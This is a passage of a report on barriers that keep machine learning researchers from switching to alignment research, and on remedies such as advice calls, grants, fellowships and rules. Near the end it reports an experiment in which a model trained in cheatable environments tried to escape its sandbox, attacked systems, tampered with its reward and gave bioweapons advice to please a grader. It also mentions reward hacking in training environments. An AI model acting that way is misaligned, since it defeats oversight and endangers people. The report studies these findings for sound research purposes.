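Two of the 17 safety experts thought their own colleagues had been too quick to dismiss researchers who work on racism, sexism and other present harms. Adam Gleave, who founded the safety organisation FAR.AI, said that both groups want more testing and independent audits, and that they share many technical problems. Roytburg and Miller mapped the links between more than 6,000 papers on safety and ethics and found that the two groups still mostly keep to themselves.

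### Raising the subject with colleagues

The PhD student who talked to 100 to 200 academics, mostly other PhD students, found them more open to the subject than he had expected. Alarm put them off most. When he began with extinction, they took him less seriously, and some suspected him of showing off or of using a tiny chance of an enormous harm to win the argument. He found this understandable, since he was also sceptical when people predicted extinction from nuclear power plants or fertilizer without explaining how it would happen.

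He did better when he began with a technical problem, such as how hard it is to see what a neural network is doing, and mentioned extinction only if someone asked. He also stopped trying to convert people and instead explained why some people worry about AI, which worked better. He wrote that people who first hear about a problem from someone determined to convince them can feel as if Jehovah's Witnesses are bothering them.

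Many of the obstacles he met had nothing to do with tone. Most academics thought deliberate misuse, such as state surveillance, was a much bigger danger than a system with the wrong goals. Some took AI safety to mean fairness or self-driving cars. Even those who agreed the problem was serious and knew they could contribute rarely changed what they did, though he knew of a few people who had entered the field after talking to him. Better manners seem to have improved his conversations but had much less effect on people's careers.

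An engineer who had worked at a large technology company's AI lab recalls that it was considered rude there to mention the safety of very advanced AI, even over lunch. Doing so distracted colleagues from a problem they found absorbing and implied that work they cared about might be harmful. It was also low-status, because colleagues associated the subject with LessWrong and assumed that anyone who raised it had right-wing views on diversity and cared more about imaginary dangers than about people who were suffering now.

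The engineer concluded that most people in machine learning pick up from other people's reactions which moral questions belong to their job, so better arguments have little effect. But only the low status was related to the safety community's culture, since a stranger who had never heard of LessWrong would have been just as distracting and rude. Another participant in the same discussion attributed the silence to the "AI winters", periods when overpromising had discredited the field and made it embarrassing to talk about human-level AI.

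Both accounts are recollections by people sympathetic to AI safety, who may find it easier to blame tone or office politics than a weak argument. The accounts also date from around 2022, and the engineer's group wasn't working on anything like general AI. By the time AI company employees signed their open letter in July 2026, the subject was no longer taboo among them.

Researchers' reactions may also depend on who presents the arguments. In *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers*, Gates suspected that interviewers have to belong to the researchers' own world to some extent, and thought it helped to be friendly, know the field and have a post at Stanford. Politics may also affect how researchers respond. An academic who had discussed AI safety with 30 to 50 faculty members found left-leaning ones more responsive to concerns about algorithmic bias and unemployment, and conservative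 ones surprisingly interested in extinction.

### Who does and funds the research now

A researcher who objects only to the safety community's manners or politics could avoid most of both, because a good deal of safety research now happens outside that community. Only about one in six of the 2026 safety papers searchable in the conference count had links to dedicated safety organisations, training programmes or funders. *A genealogy of AI safety* found that government funding overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, as public bodies in Britain, Canada, Australia, the United States and the European Union began to fund the field. Investors have also put about $268 million into safety start-ups.

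Some of these newer workplaces have ties to the old community. Worry about AI risk played some part in the founding of OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind. METR has hired people from funders and recruiters linked to effective altruism. It grew out of the nonprofit of Paul Christiano, who later became head of safety at the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation. A paper with no formal links to the community may also have authors who read LessWrong every day.

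University groups are therefore the safest choice for someone who wants to keep their distance, and dedicated nonprofits are the worst. The topic probably matters too, because many of the papers without links are likely to be about subjects such as jailbreaks, and a researcher who wants to study scheming will find it harder to avoid the old community. But the choice of workplace can be enough to change a decision. If Nadia joined a university group and met the people she dislikes a fifth as often, the cost of their company might fall from $250,000 to $50,000. Her total private cost would then be $350,000, less than the $500,000 at which she values the work, so she should switch.

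The argument that AI alignment is a problem is no weaker if its advocates are arrogant, poorly read or unpleasant. Their character matters more when a listener has to take their word for something. A researcher who can't judge a forecast of catastrophe has good reason to discount it if the forecaster is often overconfident. But machine learning researchers can judge much of the evidence themselves, such as whether a model cheats on an impossible coding task.

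### Whether culture keeps researchers away

No study seems to have identified researchers who would have switched to alignment if they had liked the safety community better. Most of the people who complain about its culture are poor examples of researchers it kept away. Krueger, Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Turner all worked on safety anyway. Cho didn't, but he also rejected the idea that AI is going to kill everyone, so he had a reason to stay away regardless of the culture.

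Gates's interviews are evidence that culture was not the main barrier, at least in 2022. More than half of the researchers who accepted the alignment-problem argument had never heard of AI alignment, so they are unlikely to have had strong feelings about the people who work on it. Yet most of those who accepted the argument and gave a usable answer did not want to work on alignment. Many more researchers have heard of the field since then, and some will have come to dislike it.

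Interest among newcomers has also grown despite the community's reputation. Transformer reports that applications to MATS, a programme that pairs early-career researchers with alignment mentors, rose about twentyfold in three years, even though donors linked to effective altruism help fund it. Saphra describes safety as a "super, super hot topic" among students. This is weak evidence about established researchers, and application counts leave out people who didn't apply because the culture put them off.

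Dislike may also deter researchers indirectly. An essay urging more people to take up alignment describes how the field looks from a distance: a crowded, well-funded cause that a reader may have come to find slightly distasteful. Its author once saw the field in much the same way, but changed their mind after discovering how few people were working on the problem. A loud community can seem larger than it is, and a researcher who thinks hundreds of people are already working on alignment will see little reason to join them.

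People who avoided the field because of its culture may never have considered a safety job, so a survey of people who turned one down would miss them. An experiment could reach them by giving researchers the same description of an alignment project, but telling half that a university laboratory runs it and half that a nonprofit funded by effective altruists does. If more of the first half asked to join, the difference would measure the effect of the association with effective altruism. The experiment would work best with only researchers who already accept the risk arguments, since someone like Cho would probably turn down both versions.

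## Which barriers policy and field-building can change

Researchers may not know what keeps them out of alignment research, or may not want to admit it, so another way to find out is to lower one barrier and see who switches. Better-paid safety posts should attract some of them if pay is the barrier, and advice should help if they don't know where to start. Charities, governments and companies have tried several such remedies since 2023, though few have published what the people they helped did afterwards.

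The result is harder to interpret when nobody moves. Suppose a researcher values switching at $100,000, but would lose $150,000 in pay and professional standing she values at another $150,000. She would stay if a safety employer only matched her pay, or if someone only protected her standing, because the remaining loss would still exceed $100,000. Anyone who tried the two remedies separately could wrongly conclude that neither loss mattered, even though she would move if both remedies were combined.

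### Arkose's calls

Arkose, a nonprofit that Gates founded after the 2022 interviews, held one-on-one calls with 311 experienced machine learning professionals between December 2023 and June 2025 to try to bring them into safety research. The calls lasted 37 minutes on average, and 96% of participants had only one. According to Arkose, its callers introduced the catastrophic risks from AI, connected safety research to the participant's expertise, and suggested jobs, grants or training that might suit them. The calls therefore mainly helped people who didn't know the field or didn't know what to do in it.

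Arkose emailed 200 to 500 professionals a week, and 2.3% replied. Emails to people who had published at the main machine learning conferences led to 179 of the calls. Arkose judged that 46% of the people it reached this way had no prior knowledge of AI safety and another 25% had heard only vague arguments. The other participants tended to know more, since many came through organisations such as MATS and 80,000 Hours.

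Just over half of participants (52%) gave feedback right after the call, and 78% of those said it had accelerated their involvement in AI safety. That is about 41% of all participants. The true share could be as high as 89% if all the others felt the same way, but people who found the call useless were probably less likely to give feedback.

The acceleration was usually small. Of the first 86 people to give feedback, about 62% reported an acceleration of up to three months, 14% reported three to twelve months, and three people reported a significant change of trajectory. That last number was still three when Arkose had 115 answers.

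A call that gets someone involved three months sooner than they otherwise would have adds at most three months of work. That could still justify the cost, which Arkose put at about $1,000 per call. If Nadia's 5 units of risk reduction, worth $500,000 to her, came from a 20-year career, two months of her full-time safety work would be worth about $4,000. But some participants may have meant only that they would read a few papers sooner.

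This feedback cannot show whether the calls changed anyone's career. Participants were predicting their own behaviour at the end of a friendly conversation, and Arkose had no comparison group of people who wanted a call but didn't get one. In Gates's earlier interviews, none of the 13 people who expressed interest in alignment reported any new action months later.

Arkose's six-month follow-up is more useful because it asked what people had done. Arkose had 12 responses when it had held 223 calls, some of them too recent for a six-month follow-up. Five people had applied for new jobs because of the call, though that doesn't mean they got them, and three had done research they would not otherwise have done. Even if these 12 were typical, five out of 12 is compatible with a true share of job applicants anywhere from 15% to 72%. They probably weren't typical, since people who had done something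 had more reason to reply. When a reader later asked about participants' career changes, Arkose said that privacy made it hard to share specific successes, and released only a graph of people's six-month answers.

The calls probably got some researchers to do things they had been putting off, but rarely changed the direction of anyone's career. That is still a reason to offer advice. In the discussion of *Analysis of AI Safety surveys for field-building insights*, an organiser of the AI Safety Support survey recalls that somewhere between 20% and 70% of respondents wanted a kind of help that already existed.

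Arkose closed because it ran out of money. It had applied to all the major funders of this kind of work, and several said it was close to their bar. Most gave little or no feedback. Arkose guessed that funders might have worried that a poor call would put a senior researcher off the subject. Its closure is therefore weak evidence about whether the calls worked. The earlier fall in its response rate, from 2.9% to 1.7% after a change of director, is more worrying. Arkose blamed this partly on the new director's time zone and partly on having already contacted the people it thought most likely to be interested.

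### Grants and computing power

Grants are most useful to academics, who need money for students and experiments. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and a coalition of governments, companies and charities set up a fund for alignment research. According to the institute's *The Alignment Project*, the first round gave over £27 million to more than 60 projects, in grants of £50,000 to £1 million. The average grant of about £450,000 would pay three research associates for three years at the Alan Turing Institute's rates, before overheads. Recipients can also get computing power and advice from the AI Security Institute's alignment team. The fund lowers several barriers at once, which helps recipients but makes it harder to learn which barrier mattered.

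Gradually moving a research group to alignment can take four or five years, and the fund may not last long enough for a professor to plan around it. The British government announced the first grants in February 2026 in *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* and promised a second round that summer. By August, the institute thought it "unlikely" that it would run a similar programme in 2026, though it expected to offer other academic grants.

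Philanthropic funders also have large sums to give. The grant-listing site Granted AI describes a call from Coefficient Giving that offers about $40 million for technical safety research, and more if enough good proposals arrive. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* reports that its total giving across all causes rose by over 50% in 2025. The safety organisation FAR.AI has $12 million from the same funder for academics and independent researchers. But its *Grantmaking* explains that FAR.AI can consider only researchers whom established experts nominate, because it has too few people to evaluate applications. A computer vision professor who knows nobody in AI safety is unlikely to be nominated, yet a grant to such a person is more likely to cause a switch than a grant to someone already in the field. FAR.AI plans to launch public calls for proposals.

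Some researchers mainly need computing power. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (August 2026) offered up to $50,000 in credits for safety research on open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify. That would pay for many experiments on small models, but it doesn't help researchers who want to study the newest systems before their release.

None of these funders seems to have published how many recipients were new to alignment, or how many stayed with it after the money ended. A professor can also win a grant by describing existing work as alignment research. The best evidence that grants can change what people work on is Myers's study of biomedical scientists. Few of those scientists applied unless a call for proposals was already close to their work, so an alignment grant would probably move a reinforcement learning group more easily than one that studies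 medical scans.

The Alignment Project could find out at little cost whether its grants increase the amount of alignment research. It could count the alignment papers published over the next five years by researchers who narrowly won a grant and by those who narrowly missed one. If the two groups publish about the same number, the fund has mostly paid for work that would have happened anyway.

### Fellowships and mid-career placements

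MATS offered its summer 2026 fellows 12 weeks of mentored research with a $15,000 stipend, a $12,000 computing budget, housing, and meals. About three quarters of fellows continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS estimates that about 80% of its alumni now work directly on AI safety or security.

It is hard to know how much of this MATS caused. Most applicants already want a safety career, and MATS picks the most promising. If 70% of its fellows would have entered the field anyway, MATS brought in only another 10%, though it may also have made the others better researchers. MATS could estimate its effect by tracking the careers of applicants it narrowly rejected.

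Early in a career, a shortage of places seems to be a bigger barrier than a shortage of willing people. Larkin (2026), in *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map*, repeats an estimate that selective full-time programmes accept about 3–10% of applicants, and that Anthropic's fellowship accepts 1.6% of more than 2,000, or a little over 30 people. Better pay or more persuasive arguments would mainly increase the number of people applying for these places.

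Experienced researchers have had fewer options designed for them. In August 2026, MATS opened applications for a Residency that pays $155,000 to $285,000 a year for 6 to 24 months, with no preset limit on computing power and up to $25,000 for relocation. MATS's *Bridge, Anchor, and Incubation* describes one of the three tracks, Bridge, as suitable for professors and "AI capabilities researchers switching into safety". Bridge residents get time to learn the field and build a record of safety work, and help finding a position afterwards. Academics can spend a sabbatical on it, and MATS may let some of them do it part-time.

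Bridge is close to a direct test of whether expertise that doesn't transfer keeps people out of alignment research. It is a poorer test of whether pay does, because the top of its pay range is $10,000 below the bottom of OpenAI's range for a capabilities researcher in reinforcement learning. MATS recommends a grant instead for anyone whose main problem is funding or computing power. The first residents start in early 2027, so there are no results yet. The three tracks together will take at most 30 residents a year, too few to change the size of the field much even if all of them stay.

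Anthropic offers similar programs at both career stages. Its four-month safety fellowship pays $3,850 a week in the United States, according to Business Today's *Anthropic AI Safety Fellowship 2026*. Anthropic reports that over 35% of past fellows later worked full-time on safety there. Larkin lists a newer Anthropic Residency, a paid placement of six weeks to six months for established technical leaders.

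A paid placement doesn't help people the field rejects for bad reasons. In the discussion of *New talent is coming to AI safety what happens next*, someone with over 20 years in public health says several people told them that former government employees are too rigid for AI work. Machine learning researchers are probably less likely to be rejected this way, but an older academic with an unfashionable specialty might be.

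### Publication venues and faculty posts

Academics can now publish safety research far more easily than in 2019. The number of safety papers has grown since then, perhaps because academics take up a topic once they can publish on it, though their interest may have grown before publishing became easier.

Some academics don't seem to know how much the field of AI safety has changed. On its calls, Arkose often found it useful to stress that safety is a serious field whose papers appear at top conferences and whose researchers can get funding. Telling people this takes little effort, and would be worth doing even if it led only a few of them to switch.

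Faculty posts could matter more than grants to PhD students, who need a job at the end of their training. A professor appointed to work on alignment can also supervise students for decades. However, a post is a much larger commitment, and nobody seems to have measured whether new posts draw people into alignment who would otherwise have worked on something else.

Universities could also protect their current faculty by giving those who change fields an extra year before the tenure decision. The assistant professor in the earlier example, who changed topic and fell two papers short of what the department expected, could use that year to make up the difference. Many universities already give new parents extra time, so extending this to a change of field would need no new procedure. A university could test the policy by offering the extension to some departments before others and comparing how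 many people change topic.

### Public rules and reassignment by employers

Governments can create demand for safety researchers by hiring them. The UK AI Security Institute has recruited over 100 technical staff, including senior people from OpenAI and Google DeepMind. It pays far less than those companies, so pay evidently wasn't decisive for the people who left them to join, but it may have deterred others from applying.

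A government could also require companies to do work that needs more safety staff. For example, a law could require people to read 1% of the transcripts that Anthropic's monitors flag. That would be about 1,000 transcripts a week, 20 times as many as people read now.

Another rule could cover training environments, the simulated tasks in which a model learns by reinforcement. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that by spring 2026 the company was building these faster than it could check them for ways a model could cheat. Software flagged suspicious environments, but people had to judge each case and wrongly dismissed some of the warnings. If the law required independent certification of training environments, companies and auditors would need people who know reinforcement learning, and those people could use most of their existing expertise.

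There seem to be no data on the outcomes of such rules. Companies might fill the new posts with researchers from universities and nonprofits, which would only move researchers between employers. They might also hire compliance staff to complete forms, which would add little to alignment research. A rule is more likely to bring in new researchers if it requires technical work and gives companies a few years to train people for it.

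Employers can move staff much faster. In the same August 2026 post, Anthropic said it had temporarily moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work. The effort began in early April, after the company decided its exposure to attack was growing faster than its defences. It paused most new product features, and some researchers left pretraining or reinforcement learning to work on safeguards and security. Each team had to meet strict conditions before returning to its previous work, and most had done so by early summer.

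These 150 people were about a quarter as many as the 620 full-time technical safety staff in the September 2025 headcount, but they did not switch to alignment research. The wider effort included removing accounts' standing access to model weights, blocking outgoing traffic from computing clusters and retiring old infrastructure. Such work makes a model harder to steal or misuse, and may stop it from getting out, but it doesn't change what the model tries to do. The engineers came from product teams, not capabilities research, and most went back within months. The researchers who moved to safeguards came closer to switching, but Anthropic doesn't say how many there were.

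In a separate decision in April, Anthropic froze all changes to its production training environments for about a month and asked the people who had built them to test and repair them. The company flagged more than 10% of the environments for problems, including ways for a model to earn a reward without doing the task. The builders spent the month on a central alignment problem without having to find a new job or be convinced that AI might kill everyone. They also had little reason to fear falling behind their colleagues, because the freeze applied to everyone.

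This is good evidence that technical staff will do safety-related work when their employer assigns it to them, but it doesn't show whether they would choose that work or continue it once the employer stopped asking. A company can also reverse its decision to assign the work as quickly as it made it.

### How strong the evidence is

In the table below, "moderate" means somebody compared similar people with and without the remedy. "Weak" means people moved or reported a change, but nobody made this comparison. "Untested" means the remedy could plausibly help, and a dash means it has no obvious effect on the barrier.

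| Barrier | Advice | Grants and computing | Fellowships and placements | Venues and posts | Rules and reassignment |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Not knowing where to start | Weak | Untested | Weak | Untested | Weak |
| Weak belief in the risk | Weak | – | – | – | – |
| Doubt that alignment can succeed | Untested | Untested | Untested | – | – |
| Belief that present work helps | Untested | – | – | – | – |
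| Pay | – | – | Untested | Untested | Weak |
| Professional standing | Untested | Untested | Untested | Weak | Weak |
| Expertise that does not transfer | – | Moderate, but from biomedicine | Weak | Untested | Weak |
| Dislike of the safety community | – | Untested | – | Untested | Untested |

Concerns about professional standing, lack of expertise and not knowing where to start seem the easiest barriers to change. Alignment research has already become easier to publish, a paid placement can give researchers time to learn, and an adviser can suggest a project. Pay could be changed in principle, but a charity would need a great deal of money to match a frontier company's shares, and the company may already pay its own safety researchers as much as its other researchers. Public grants and university posts might also reach people who dislike the safety community, since these people could do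 the research without joining it.

Most of the expensive remedies reduce what a researcher loses by switching, and do nothing about a belief that present work already helps.

### Barriers that only evidence about AI can move

Some barriers are disagreements about AI itself, such as whether alignment research can succeed, how soon dangerous systems will arrive and whether ordinary development will make them safe. Funders can pay for experiments that help to resolve these disagreements, but a fellowship is unlikely to change a well-informed sceptic's mind.

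Evidence such as an experiment in Anthropic's August post could change someone's mind. The company deliberately trained a model in 80 real environments where models could cheat. In simulated tests, this model tried to break out of its isolated computer, attacked other systems and tampered with its own reward. To satisfy an automated grader, it also gave advice on building biological weapons. The same model did not behave as badly before the extra training, and neither did any of the company's public models that took the cybersecurity tests.

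A researcher who thought that cheating on coding tests was a harmless quirk should take this seriously. It also offers a specific cause to study for anyone who found alignment too vague. But another language model simulated the results of every action, so nobody knows how far the behaviour would carry over to real systems. Anthropic also has an interest in showing that its precautions worked.

The experiment could persuade some researchers to stay in their current jobs. If faulty training environments cause serious misalignment, an engineer who repairs them as part of an ordinary reinforcement learning job may already be reducing the risk. Better evidence can therefore make researchers value their current work more, as well as alignment research, so it may not always help recruiters.

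### Researchers who should stay

Some researchers are right not to switch. A computer security specialist who protects model weights from theft may reduce AI risk more than she would as a beginner in interpretability. The same may be true of a statistician whose methods safety teams already use. If so, persuading either of them to switch would increase the risk, even though it would add to the number of alignment researchers.

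Competition for places gives some people another good reason to stay. Suppose a fellowship has 30 places and a researcher would come thirtieth. If she doesn't apply, the next person gets the place, and the field loses only the difference in what the two would contribute. A professor who turns an existing group to alignment doesn't take anyone's place, and Arkose thought academics were especially well suited to doing alignment research with little help from the safety community. Professors are therefore better targets for recruiters than more strong applicants for a crowded programme, provided they can get funding.

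### Absorption into capabilities work

One objection to recruitment is that people who enter the field through safety may end up making AI more capable. A recruit who learns to train large models at a safety programme has skills that capabilities teams also want. Even if 80% of MATS alumni work on safety or security, some of the other 20% may work on capabilities, and MATS's figure doesn't count them separately.

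Fellowship programmes can also widen beyond safety. Anthropic's now include reinforcement learning and the performance of machine learning systems. Business Today's *Anthropic opens applications for 2027 STEM & conceptual reasoning fellowships* describes newer four-month posts for scientists, philosophers and others to help Claude reason better about hard problems. Anthropic says it now uses the first group of scientists' datasets and tests in training Claude. These posts pay $100,000 to $167,000 for the four months, equivalent to $300,000 to $500,000 a year, while the safety fellowship pays about $200,000 a year. The difference may reflect experience, since the science posts require a PhD, but a researcher eligible for both could easily end up improving Claude's abilities instead of working on safety.

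Whether the absorption of recruits into capabilities work outweighs the benefits of recruiting them depends on how many move and how replaceable they are. For example, if each recruit who stays in safety removes 5 units of risk and each who moves to capabilities adds 4, then 56 out of 100 would have to move before the programme did more harm than good. If other people would have done 90% of that capabilities work anyway, each recruit who moves adds only 0.4 units, and 93 would have to move.

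On these invented numbers, the objection is weak for a programme that keeps most of its recruits in safety. It is weaker still for recruits from capabilities teams, because little has changed if they return to their old work. It is most serious for a talented outsider, such as a mathematician who would never have considered an AI company if a safety programme hadn't introduced her to one. Programmes that want to reduce the danger could publish how many alumni end up on capabilities teams.

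### A shortage of mentors

Another objection is that the field has more than enough willing beginners but lacks senior people who can supervise research and judge proposals. FAR.AI's need for nominations and the low acceptance rates of fellowships both support this. Arkose conceded that many of the best jobs were very competitive, and that the field might be short of highly talented researchers in particular.

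Suppose 100 mentors take four fellows each, and 5,000 people apply for the 400 places. A campaign that attracts another 1,000 applicants adds no places, though it may slightly raise the quality of the fellows. Persuading ten experienced researchers to become mentors adds 40 places. The shortage of mentors is therefore a good argument against more outreach to students, but not against recruiting established researchers, who might relieve it.

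Experienced researchers who switch to alignment couldn't relieve the shortage of mentors immediately. A professor who has supervised 20 PhD students knows how to run a project but may not know which alignment ideas have already failed, and will at first need advice from experts who are already overworked. Arkose kept a list of 41 experts to whom it could introduce researchers. Of the 14 participants who gave feedback on an introduction, nine had spoken to the expert, and all nine called the connection valuable or extremely valuable. Programmes could make better use of scarce mentors by having them give a few hours of advice to people who can already lead a group, and saving long supervision for those who can't.

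### A study to find the binding barrier

A large randomised experiment could show which barrier keeps people out. It would need about 800 machine learning researchers who put the chance of an AI catastrophe at 5% or more but work mainly on something else. Everyone would receive the same list of safety openings and nearby research projects. Separate coin tosses would then decide whether each person also received any of four offers:

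- someone makes up any lost income for two years;
- the researcher gets three paid months to learn the field with a mentor;
- the employer keeps the old post open and allows an extra year before any tenure or promotion decision;
- the researcher spends a day examining the best recent evidence, for and against, on whether alignment research is making progress.

The study could test all four offers on the same 800 people, with each offer going to about 400 of them. If 2% of people without a given offer switched and 6% of those with it did, the study would have about an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Some people would receive several offers at once, including some who would switch only if they kept both their pay and their standing. Measuring the effect of every combination accurately would need a much larger sample.

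The organisers would ask everyone at the start how much risk they expect to remove through their present work and through safety work, and ask again a year later. If people who received only the income offer lowered their estimates for their present work, some of their earlier confidence in it was probably rationalisation. If hardly anyone switched even with all four offers, the personal drawbacks of switching were probably not the main obstacle, and the estimates might explain why people stayed.

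Three years later, judges who didn't know which offer each person had received would use that person's papers and job, not self-reported interest, to decide whether they had switched fully, partially or not at all. The judges would also record who had moved to a capabilities team and who was supervising other safety researchers, to test the two objections to recruitment.

If one in ten people accepted the income offer, at $150,000 a year each, that part of the study would cost $12 million, about a third of what the Alignment Project gave away in its first round. Finding participants might be harder. At Arkose's response rate, getting 800 replies would require about 35,000 invitations, more than the number of people who attended NeurIPS in 2025. The organisers would probably have to pay people to answer the first survey, and even then would learn little about researchers who refuse all contact.

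A smaller study could begin with the next MATS Residency. MATS could assign some of its last places by lottery among applicants it considers equally good, then follow both winners and losers. If 12 of 15 winners were working on safety two years later, compared with 5 of 15 losers, luck alone would produce a gap that large about one time in 40. The study wouldn't separate the effect of pay from that of learning time or mentoring, and it would cover only people who already wanted to move. MATS already asks applicants what they would do without a place, so it could also compare the losers' answers with what they went on to do and learn how well researchers predict their own careers.
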